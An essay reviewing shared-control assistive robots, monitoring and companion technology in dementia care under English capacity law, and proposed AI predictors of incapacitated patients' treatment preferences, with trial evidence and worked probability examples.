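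Some people do not want more control over an assistive device. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), people testing an artificial hand were most accurate in manual mode but liked it least because it took constant effort. They rated the autonomous mode fairly highly despite its errors, though several were fascinated by how human its movements looked, and that fascination may wear off.

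Preferences about how to divide control vary too much between people and tasks for a designer to settle the division in advance, so users should probably be able to set it themselves. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes an exploratory study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries told the system how to divide control.

### Whether help replaces the user's will

The philosophical worry about shared control is that the machine will act on its own prediction and treat the result as the user's choice. Dragan and Srinivasa say the robot should execute "what the user actually wants rather than what the user commands". This aim is attractive when the command is garbled, but a machine that follows it can also filter out a clear objection as noise.

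The problem is worse because a user's feeling of being in control is poor evidence that she is, as shown by the students who did not notice that they had lost control. She may also settle for the left cup if pushing for the right one is tiring and usually fails, and a machine that learns from her past choices will then record that she likes the left cup. *BlenDAgger* already trains its robot on blended movements, which are partly the robot's own.

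But without help, the user's will has no effect. The man in Los Angeles never moved a block to the right place in 32 unaided attempts. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* argues that a device driven by brain signals may be the only way for someone who is completely paralysed to control the basics of daily life. Able-bodied people don't consciously choose how hard each finger presses on a cup either, and we still regard the drink as their own choice. The usual alternative to the robot is a human carer, who also guesses wrong and may be harder to overrule.

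This reply is more convincing about how a movement is carried out than about which movement is chosen. When the arm closed its gripper on a block the man had steered to, it was completing his choice, though in one round it picked up the wrong block. The cursor copilot went further by inferring which target he wanted. Such help can still be worthwhile, but the user needs an easy way to override it and must be able to tell when to do so. Wu and colleagues want robots to show how confident they are and what they are about to do. *SAPS* also suggests that users do not always have to give up control to get help, since the override gave the volunteers both their best results with the real arm and complete control whenever they wanted it.

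When speed and control conflict, the user should normally choose between them. In robotic surgery, the surgeon's sense of control matters mainly because it may make the operation safer for the patient. For a disabled person eating lunch with a robotic arm, being in control is part of the arm's purpose, so if she would rather take ten minutes and do it herself, the machine shouldn't treat her slowness as an error. Her preference has less weight when other people could get hurt, for example if she is driving a heavy wheelchair through a crowd.

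Robotic help is hardest to provide for people whose control signals weaken, as may happen in ALS. By Bayes' rule, the less a user's input reveals about her goal, the closer the machine's estimate stays to P(goal), the probability assigned to each goal before she did anything. If her input reveals nothing, the estimate equals P(goal), and the robotic arm brings tea at four because she usually has tea then. She may still know exactly what she wants, but the machine is no longer responding to her decision.

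## Daily care when a person can no longer decide alone

Dementia often causes the opposite problem from advanced ALS. A woman with dementia may stand in her own kitchen and say clearly that she wants to go home, meaning the house she grew up in. Her carers have to work out whether this is a decision they must respect, and the answer may change by evening.

English guidance, such as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, treats capacity as specific to one decision at one time, so a person can lose and regain it within a day. A woman may be able to follow a conversation about her tablets at ten in the morning but not at six in the evening, when she is tired or has an infection.

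A person's capacity to decide can vary from day to day, but people usually set a machine's authority once and leave it unchanged. Suppose a woman can decide for herself about going out on four days in five. A machine that always follows her decision would be wrong to do so one day in five, and one that always overrides it would be wrong on the other four. A machine that adjusted to her condition would do better, but it would need a way to detect when she had capacity. People find that out by talking to her, whereas a door sensor detects only that the door has opened.

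### A day at home

Joan, an invented example, is seventy-nine, has moderate dementia and lives alone in a flat in England. A carer visits every morning, and her son lives twenty minutes away.

At eight, a dispenser beeps and releases Joan's blood pressure tablet. The machine decides that the dose is due and, half an hour later, whether to alert her son that she missed it. It can detect that the tablet has left the tray but not that she has swallowed it. If it wrongly reports a missed dose, her son may phone and talk her into taking a second tablet. If it wrongly records the dose as taken, nobody checks and she goes without. Joan can overrule the dispenser by ignoring it, and she is entitled to refuse a tablet if she understands what it is for. But she may have forgotten to take it, and the dispenser records a refusal and a lapse of memory the same way.

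Joan refuses a wash when her carer arrives. Although a person does the washing, the care agency's app lists it as a task and alerts the office if the carer doesn't tick it off. The app therefore determines when a refusal is treated as a problem. The carer can overrule it by recording a reason, and can warm the bathroom and ask again later. If the app never raises an alert, a sore on Joan's back may go unnoticed for weeks. If it raises one after every refusal, a carer with four more visits to make has a reason to hurry Joan into the shower, which would frighten her and might be unlawful.

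In the afternoon, a robotic pet starts calling because Joan hasn't touched it for an hour. The robot decides when to seek her attention, but she can put it in a cupboard, and her son or the carer can switch it off. She has a lonelier afternoon if it stays quiet when she would have liked company. If it calls while she is trying to rest, she may get up to feed it and worry when it doesn't eat.

At six, Joan gets down on the floor to look for a slipper, and a sensor on the wall classifies the movement. The designer has already set how probable a fall must be before the system calls for help. Suppose the designer thinks a missed fall is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that she has fallen, the alarm should sound when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51, about 2 per cent. Of the alarms that only just reach this threshold, about 98 in 100 will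 be false. Joan can cancel an alarm by answering the call centre, if she understands where the voice is coming from. If the system misses a fall, she could lie on the floor all night. If it often raises false alarms, strangers will keep coming to the flat and her son will learn to ignore his phone. Nobody asked Joan about the figure of fifty, although it is a judgement about what matters in her life.

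A woman who can no longer make decisions alone opens her front door at two in the morning. A sensor triggers an alert that wakes her son, who then decides whether to call her, drive over or go back to sleep. If the sensor fails, she may be outside in the cold for hours, but if it wakes him every time she looks into the corridor, he may conclude after a month that she can't go on living alone. The sensor lets her leave while someone comes to find her, whereas an automatic lock would keep her inside with no way to override it, even in a fire.

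### Best interests and the least restrictive option

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs most of these conflicts. Joan's carers must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They cannot treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. The Act's official notes suggest making sure she is somewhere comfortable, or bringing in an expert who can help her express her views.

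If she does lack capacity for a decision, whoever makes it must act in her best interests. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists what the decision-maker must consider: her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, the opinions of people close to her, and those of any attorney or court-appointed deputy. The decision-maker must also consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the purpose equally well. However, the Medical Protection Society's *MCA general principles* notes that a person's best interests sometimes require an option that is not the least restrictive.

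These principles favour the sensor over the lock as long as somebody can reach Joan in time. They also count against settings that nobody revisits. Locking her door automatically at ten every night because someone decided last spring that she lacked capacity reverses the presumption that she has it. Before the wash, the carer has to find out whether Joan understands the choice, and may learn that she objects only to the cold. The Act permits restraint only when the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to Joan, and only in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is.

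A separate body of law applies when care amounts to detention, and it changed in 2026. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal procedure and access to a court when the state is responsible for depriving someone of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that people who lacked capacity to decide where to live were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were content. *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026) reports that requests for authorisation rose from 13,700 in the year before that judgment to 332,455 in 2023/24. *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) describes a backlog of more than 120,000 cases.

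On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. To decide whether someone is deprived of liberty, judges and care staff must now consider all the circumstances, including the purpose and effects of the restrictions. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* explains that a person who lacks capacity to decide about her care may still validly consent to confinement if she is sufficiently aware of her situation and shows by her words or conduct that she accepts it. The change took effect immediately across the UK, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026).

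Under the new approach, a door sensor and a camera are less likely to trigger an independent check for someone like Joan. Supporters can fairly say that the old system used scarce assessors' time on people who were happy where they were. But the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports alarm among disability charities. Machines add another concern, because a care home could use a companion robot to keep a resident calm, and an assessor might then take her calm as acceptance of being there.

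The courts seem to require more than a good mood as evidence of consent. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes an early ruling on a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism. The judge decided that the man could express preferences but had not shown enough understanding of his living arrangements to consent to them. The judge still found no deprivation of liberty, because the restrictions protected him and helped him take part in daily life. It is still unclear how the test applies to people whose capacity fluctuates or who object.

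The new idea of consent doesn't apply to washing someone. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* says that the judgment does not determine whether someone consents to care or treatment, and that providers' duties under the Mental Capacity Act have not changed. Joan may be content to live in her flat and still refuse to get into the shower.

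### Whether anyone may decide for her

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to give them the support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the status of having rights and being able to make decisions that the law recognises. It is distinct from decision-making capacity, which is a person's ability to make decisions.

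The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets Article 12 as ruling out substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a disabled person based on what is objectively best for them. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee argued that taking away a person's legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills is discrimination. It wants states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee says supporters should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their best interests.

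Critics of this interpretation point out that Article 12 does not explicitly ban substitute decisions. It calls for safeguards to keep measures proportionate, as short as possible and regularly reviewed. Those safeguards are easier to explain if the drafters expected that someone would occasionally have to decide for another person. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states as a court's judgment would.

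The central difficulty is what to do when a person's wishes conflict. At two in the morning Joan wants to go out in her nightdress to meet her mother. She has also said for years that she wants to stay in her flat, and she won't be able to if she gets hurt. A supporter who brings her back inside can claim to be following her deeper preference. Critics reply that the supporter chose which preference to follow, and so made the decision for her while calling it support. Defenders of the committee's interpretation answer that the supporter at least has to justify the choice by what Joan values, whereas under a best-interests standard a carer can appeal to safety in general.

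The critics seem right that somebody must sometimes decide for Joan. But most decisions in her day aren't like the one at two in the morning. The committee worries that a diagnosis becomes a general permission to overrule people, and this worry applies well to machines that someone sets once. A tablet reminder or a picture board for choosing lunch is support under either interpretation. A lock used regardless of what she wants is hard to justify under the committee's interpretation, and the Mental Capacity Act requires a reason that applies on the night it is used.

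### What trials have found

If monitoring kept people with dementia in their own homes for longer, that would be a strong reason to accept it. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, tested whether it does with 495 people in England. They randomly assigned about half to be assessed and given the sensors, reminders and alarms that seemed suitable, and limited the others to smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

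After adjusting for initial disability, the fully equipped group moved into care at 0.84 times the rate of the other group. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the true effect could be a worthwhile delay or a slightly earlier move. The equipment did not prove cost-effective either.

Fewer people in the equipped group moved into care because they could no longer manage daily activities (14 against 29), but more moved because of safety concerns (12 against 4). The numbers are small, so this could be chance, or sensors may show relatives risks they would not otherwise have known about, as with Joan's son and the front door. Interviews in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* support the second explanation, because activity data sometimes gave carers new worries.

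People with the full equipment also rated their own health-related quality of life lower, but relatives' ratings did not differ, and neither did changes from the start of the trial, so the lower ratings are weak evidence that the devices made anyone unhappy. The installed devices often did not match what the assessment recommended, a problem Howard and colleagues consider typical of English social care. Recruitment ended in 2016, so a trial of current sensors might have different results. For now, the favourable evidence on newer home sensors is mostly what staff, relatives and users say about them.

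Companion robots have somewhat better results, mostly on agitation. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 papers on randomised trials with 705 participants. Several papers report on the same trial, so the number of separate trials is closer to nine. Robots reduced agitation by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. They also reduced anxiety, but only two trials measured it, and an earlier pooled analysis cited in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* found no effect. Fan and colleagues found no significant effect on cognition, depression, overall psychiatric symptoms or quality of life.

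Most trials had staff or therapists lead the sessions, which makes the robot less useful to a short-staffed home. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, therefore asked staff in six Japanese group homes to put Paro, the robotic seal, on a table and invite residents to play, but otherwise not to take part. For a month, some homes held one hour-long session a week and others held three. Among the 85 residents analysed, the difference in symptom severity favoured three sessions by 2 points on a 36-point scale, but it was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval from 4.1 points better to 0.15 worse). Carers' ratings of their own burden fell by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale with three sessions than with one, which was significant.

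This trial is weak evidence for leaving residents alone with a robot. Every home had Paro, so the trial only compared a little use with more. A senior care worker filled in the ratings and presumably knew how often the robot was used. Covid-19 stopped the trial early, well short of the planned 147 participants, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro. The team also excluded people who showed an aversion to the robot, so the results don't apply to residents who dislike it.

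*Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025) reports more encouraging results for cognition from a Korean trial. Over six weeks, 33 people at day centres had twelve 50-minute sessions with the robot, while another 33 had usual care. The robot group gained 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test, compared with 0.1 for the usual-care group. That difference is large, but the robot group also had ten hours of organised activity that the other group did not, so the robot itself may account for only part of it. The trial found no significant difference in depression.

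There is much less evidence on systems that hold conversations. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, found 40 studies, 24 of them on social robots. Only eight were randomised, and Chan and colleagues judged none to be at low risk of bias. The largest, with 274 participants, tested an automated programme for relatives and friends caring for someone with dementia. After a month, the carers' depression and sense of burden had fallen by about a third of a standard deviation more than in a group still waiting for the programme.

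Nobody has yet compared a chatbot built on a large language model with usual care in an adequately sized trial. The most striking result so far is that average conversations with one system for care-home residents rose from under three minutes to nearly 54 when researchers upgraded it to GPT-3.5. But long conversations are poor evidence of benefit, or even of understanding. In another study, a pair of robots made about 78 errors for every 100 words people spoke to them, yet conversations still lasted almost thirteen minutes on average.

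### Deception and company

Joan may chat happily to a machine that recognises hardly anything she says. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that a robot cannot care about anyone, so a person who takes comfort from its apparent affection is comforted by a delusion. They held that this is bad for her even if she enjoys it, because seeing the world as it is matters to our lives.

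Joan may be deceived by a robotic pet even if many users are not. Low (2025), in *LOVOT*, asked 19 people in Singapore about a robotic companion, and 54 per cent felt that it was not a real pet. But eight of the 19 were hospital staff and only six had diagnosed dementia, so the figure is weak evidence about people like Joan. She may also know in the morning that the pet is a machine and believe by evening that it is alive.

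A better reply is that human carers also deceive people with dementia, for instance by telling a widow that her husband is at work, and that always insisting on the truth can be cruel. This makes it hard to condemn every comforting illusion. It doesn't excuse illusions that cause distress, some of which designers can avoid, for example by not making the robot cry for food. Dependence is also a risk. In a Hong Kong trial with 103 nursing-home residents, which Chan and colleagues include in their review, psychiatric symptoms got worse after researchers took a companion robot away. A home that introduces one should probably plan to keep it.

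Noel and Amanda Sharkey broadened the case against robot care in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), warning that it could reduce old people's human contact, privacy and liberty, and infantilise them. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* notes the same worry about infantilising and finds that studies of digital treatment rarely discuss ethics.

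The Sharkeys' point about human contact is probably their most serious, because lonely people have the most to lose. Care workers in Japan already visit some rooms less often once there is a sensor. Defenders answer that a carer who no longer has to check sleeping residents can spend the time talking to those who are awake. That depends on the manager, who could instead use the saved time to cut a shift. The objection is therefore strongest against homes that count time with a robot as company.

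### Watching and restraining

People with dementia and their families are divided about remote monitoring. In *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review of 58 studies of wearable devices, it was the feature people most often wanted. Some thought it made the wearer more independent, but others found it intrusive, and some participants feared that older people of the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people of North America, would find the idea of being tracked offensive.

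How intrusive monitoring is depends a lot on the alternative. One woman in the study of home sensors said they allowed her father, whose dementia was getting rapidly worse and who refused all home care, to go on living alone. For him, a sensor was less intrusive than a stranger in his home. But relatives often value monitoring for their own peace of mind, and they are also the ones who consent to it when the person can't. They can therefore have a personal interest in the decision even when they are honestly trying to do what the person would want.

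Of the errors a care machine could make, wrongly restraining someone would be the hardest to undo. The Sharkeys imagined a robot that stops a person from leaving the cooker on, and warned that the same reasoning could lead step by step to a robot that stops them from going out. Human carers can also restrain people wrongly. England created its safeguards against unlawful detention in response to a 2004 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights against the United Kingdom. A hospital had kept an autistic man who lacked capacity under its staff's complete control, with no effective way to challenge it. Carers can also leave a person in a wet bed when they are busy, or rush them when tired.

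A machine could be better in these respects because it can be patient and record everything it does. But a carer blocking a doorway can see that Joan is terrified and step aside, which a lock can't do and a robot could do only if its designers had foreseen the situation. This is a good reason for a person to make each decision about restraint, and for machines to do no more than call that person.

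Intimate care is different because some people would rather have a machine do it. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch's point about privacy at meals also applies to washing, since someone who feels humiliated when a stranger washes her might prefer a machine. If Joan said so while she could weigh the choice, her carers should count that among her past wishes. If the machine frightens her when it starts, her present feelings count too, and the carer should turn it off.

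## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Joan's carers can ask her again in the morning, but doctors often can't do that with a patient who is unconscious, or whose dementia is as advanced as that of the father with pneumonia. Somebody then has to work out what the patient would have wanted. Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, cite estimates that more than a third of elderly and psychiatric hospital inpatients lack decision-making capacity. In one study they cite, health professionals failed to recognise incapacity in 42 per cent of cases.

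People could avoid much of the guesswork by writing an advance directive, which gives treatment instructions, while they still have capacity. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the arguments, notes that most people never write one, and that directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Hospitals may also fail to record the wishes patients tell someone. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

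Without usable instructions, the decision falls to a surrogate, often under the standard of substituted judgement.

### How often surrogates are right

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate predicted their choice correctly, researchers study pairs of people who can both answer, such as married couples. They present the same imaginary cases to each person separately. For example, a husband says whether he would want a breathing machine after a severe stroke, and his wife predicts his answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the prediction matches the answer.

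*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already talked about treatment. Twenty years later, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) still relies on the finding that surrogates are wrong about a third of the time.

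*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if chance means a coin toss. A harder test is to compare them with always guessing what most patients prefer. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, always guessing "refuse" would be right 70 per cent of the time. Lamanna and Byrne cite studies in which this method was as accurate as asking the surrogate. They also report that surrogates who get it wrong have typically projected their own wishes onto the patient.

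It is hard to know how well the 68 per cent figure applies in a hospital. A healthy man answering a questionnaire may not know what he would want on a ventilator. His wife would also have more information at the bedside, where she could ask the doctors questions and ring his brother.

### Two designs for a predictor

If the preferences of most patients predict a patient's choice as well as someone who knows him can, the preferences of similar patients might predict it better. The patient preference predictor, which the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in full in 2014, is based on this idea. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), researchers would first survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and about what treatment they would want in imaginary situations. They would then fit a statistical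 model relating these characteristics to the preferences. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter his characteristics, and the model would estimate the probability that he would want a particular treatment.

For the father with pneumonia, an answer of 80 per cent would mean that about four in five survey respondents like him said they would refuse to go to hospital. He may never have expressed a view on this himself.

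Lamanna and Byrne proposed a variant that would learn from real decisions. To predict whether a patient who had lost his speech to brain cancer would want risky surgery to restore it, their algorithm would use the records of patients who had faced a similar operation and could still say yes or no. But records show what patients agreed to, which may differ from what they wanted. One prostate cancer study that Lamanna and Byrne discuss found that the best predictor of a man's treatment was his doctor's specialty. Men who saw a urologist tended to have surgery, while those who saw a radiation oncologist tended to have radiotherapy.

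The second main design is the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Rid and Wendler, describes the P4 and defends it against its critics. The P4 would start from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of general text to predict the next word. Developers would then fine-tune the model by training it further on material by or about one person, such as emails, health records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. This shifts its predictions towards what that person would be likely to write. Staff would describe the medical situation to the model and ask what the patient would choose.

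A P4 could also give reasons for its prediction. In Earp and colleagues' example, it cites a 1990 email in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive in the condition Jack's father was in after a stroke. The family could then judge for themselves how much weight to give the email.

Using a person's emails this way raises privacy concerns. Earp and colleagues would prefer that the person give permission in advance. Failing that, a surrogate could consent, or the developers could use only what the person had made public. They also point out that a hospital could run the model on its own computers, so the emails never went to a technology company.

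### What the tests have found

By April 2026 Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a prototype of the P4. The nearest thing to a test of either design is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to try to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, one used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent accuracy.

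Earp and colleagues describe this model as a preliminary "P4-like prototype", but the label overstates its resemblance to P4, because the model learned from survey answers and not from anyone's own writings. It is better evidence for Rid and Wendler's design. The comparison with partners is the most useful part, since the partners were predicting for the same people as the model. The model's margin over the older figure of 68 per cent is too small to mean much, because that figure came from different people and different questions.

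Other researchers have tested language models without fine-tuning, by giving the model some of a person's choices and asking it to predict the rest. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers a computer generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments. Given 28 of those choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy. In a further experiment, five examples gave only 53 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance.

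The same researchers got better results with kidney transplants in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). GPT-4 predicted which of two kidneys each of 605 synthetic patients would choose. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time when given one of the patient's other choices, and 80 per cent of the time when given five.

Synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones. A statistical model generated their choices by weighing a few listed features, such as how long the kidney would last, whereas a real patient may turn down a kidney because of what happened to her sister. The method also needs the patient to have answered similar questions while she had capacity, and whoever asked them could have asked about the treatment itself.

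*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models learn one person's values well from examples. The researchers gave several models 20 of a respondent's judgements about which patient should receive a donated kidney, but this did little or nothing to improve the models' predictions of that person's other judgements. A simple program fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 per cent in another, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

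*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the real situation. Fifteen people in Singapore, all over 40 and most with experience of serious illness in themselves or their families, trained a program based on GPT-4o to represent them. They told it what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then decided whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, before seeing the program's recommendation and its reasoning.

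Participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent, which is the headline result. But in nine of those cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the program's argument. The program's recommendation therefore matched what people had already chosen in 56 cases, or 75 per cent. According to the published table of choices, a rule that gave everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That rule has the advantage of hindsight because it uses the participants' own answers, but a lead of three cases in 75 is still very little evidence that the program had learned anything about the individuals.

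None of these tests involved a real decision about a patient who had lost capacity. A project using patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, may come closer, but it had spent most of 2025 in the conceptual phase, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025). It eventually aims to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives already do.

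The Harborview researcher, Ahmad, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and is later able to confirm it, which biases the sample. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024), a review of related models, warns that survivors judge their treatment with hindsight and that only a minority regret it. A program that always predicted "treat" might therefore do very well among survivors. Earp and colleagues suggest a better method, which is to ask people who are close to losing capacity what they want and compare their answers with predictions that use only earlier data. This still can't show what they would have wanted later, but the question would at least no longer be hypothetical for them.

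### When the surrogate and the machine disagree

Suppose the program for the father with pneumonia is right 75 per cent of the time and predicts that he would refuse to go to hospital. His daughter thinks he would accept, and she is right 68 per cent of the time, like the average surrogate. Suppose also that half the men in his position would refuse, that the program and the daughter are each as reliable when the true answer is refusal as when it is acceptance, and that their errors are independent.

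Imagine 200 such fathers, of whom 100 would refuse and 100 would accept. Among those who would refuse, the program correctly predicts refusal for 75, and the daughters of 32 per cent of these 75 wrongly think their father would accept. That makes 24 men. Among those who would accept, the program wrongly predicts refusal for 25, and the daughters of 68 per cent of these correctly disagree with it, which makes 17. There are therefore 41 families in this daughter's position, and in 24 of them the father would refuse:

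24 / (24 + 17) ≈ 0.59

The probability that he would refuse is about 59 per cent. If his daughter had also expected him to refuse, the probability would have been 86 per cent (51 of 59).

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If 70 per cent of men in his position would accept hospital care, the probability that he would refuse falls from 59 per cent to 38. But that adjustment is wrong if the program is a population predictor that has already taken the 70 per cent into account, because it would count the same evidence twice. Surrogates' average accuracy may not apply to this daughter. If she talked to her father about exactly this situation and is 90 per cent reliable, the probability of refusal is only 25 per cent.

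The most doubtful assumption is that the daughter's errors and the personalised program's are independent. Both might rely on a remark that the patient made ten years ago and no longer meant. Both might also find the same patients hard to predict, such as a religious man who disliked hospitals. If their errors were independent, the two would be wrong together in 8 per cent of cases. If they are instead wrong together in 20 per cent, with each still as reliable overall, their agreement is less reassuring, because they are right 76 per cent of the time when they agree, instead of 86. When they disagree, the program is right 71 per cent of the time instead of 59, because the daughter now shares more of the program's errors. And if she sees the program's answer before giving her own, hers is no longer separate evidence.

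Even if the 59 per cent figure is correct, it doesn't settle what to do, because there is still a 41 per cent chance that he would want to go to hospital, and the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. The odds of refusal are 24 to 17, or about 1.4 to 1, so keeping him at the nursing home is the better choice only if wrongly denying him treatment is less than 1.4 times as bad as wrongly imposing it. Many people would think it much worse, because he might die, whereas doctors can usually stop a treatment they have started. Others would point to the fear and confusion he would suffer in hospital. The program cannot determine which mistake is worse, and greater accuracy would not give it the standing to decide. Law and custom gave the daughter her authority without testing how well she could predict his wishes, so that authority doesn't depend on her predicting them better than the program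 does.

### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Critics object that a prediction is not a choice. Lamanna and Byrne, who favour these tools, concede that the act of deciding affirms a person's autonomy, and conclude that routinely handing the process to an algorithm would be dehumanising. Starke and Jox, in an earlier critique that Earp and colleagues answer, argued that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the personal reasoning behind his preferences, and that a language model can't do this.

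Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know *whether* Grandpa would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. Surrogates often don't know why either, and their record suggests that they understand patients deeply less often than the critics assume. This reply seems right but incomplete. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help with the factual question, but the moral claim needs an argument, which may not have to rest on the patient's autonomy. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) asks what other goals might justify such a tool.

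Ballantyne and Style, two other commentators on the P4, suggest using it to draft an advance directive that a person checks and corrects while she still has capacity. The directive she signs is then her own decision rather than a prediction. This would not help the patients the P4 was meant for, who have already lost capacity without signing a directive.

A related objection is that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of reason for deciding a patient's treatment. A man might fairly resent it if his doctors withheld treatment because people of his age, religion and marital status tend to refuse it. The P4 was meant to answer this objection by using the patient's own words, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that it fails. If his emails contain something relevant, his family would do better to read them directly, because fine-tuning strips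 out context such as the date and whether he was joking. If they contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, so the family still gets statistics about other people, possibly phrased in the patient's style.

Marchegiani instead proposes a retriever. It would search a patient's messages and records for passages relevant to the decision, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and show them word for word with their source and date. The family and doctors would interpret the passages.

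Her dilemma is a little too simple, because much of the evidence about a person lies between an explicit statement and nothing. A woman may have written hundreds of messages about hating to depend on people, visiting a friend in a care home and hoping to see her grandson finish school. None states what she would want, but a model might weigh them together better than a tired relative could. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences almost as consistently as they repeated their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani answers that the model in that study had the transcript in its input, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning, and she doubts that years of messages would fit into a model's input.

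Nobody has yet compared a finished P4 with a retriever, but the retriever looks safer for now because a family can check a quotation much more easily than a simulated opinion. When the patient has left no relevant words, a population predictor plainly labelled as one would mislead the family less than an imitation of the patient's voice.

### When preferences change

People often change their minds about treatment when they become ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. A program that perfectly reproduced everyone's earlier wishes would miss those changes. In the Singapore study, nine of the 15 participants revised their values, goals or limits on pain and cost at least once during a single workshop.

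Defenders of predictors reply that surrogates face the same difficulty, and that a P4 could include data from the patient's last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old. Both replies are fair. But if patients' own answers are this unstable, part of surrogates' 32 per cent error rate may come from that instability, and no machine could remove that part.

The problem is especially difficult after a sudden brain injury. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) argues that existing proposals neglect the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses neurological intensive care as its test case. A doctor there might need to know whether a patient would accept two weeks on a ventilator so that doctors can find out how much she will recover. A general prediction that she "would not want to live with severe disability" doesn't settle this question, because nobody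 yet knows whether she will be severely disabled.

### Bias and money

A predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time for five-sixths of patients and 50 per cent of the time for the rest is 75 per cent accurate overall. Its predictions for the smaller group would be no better than chance, even though its overall accuracy looks respectable.

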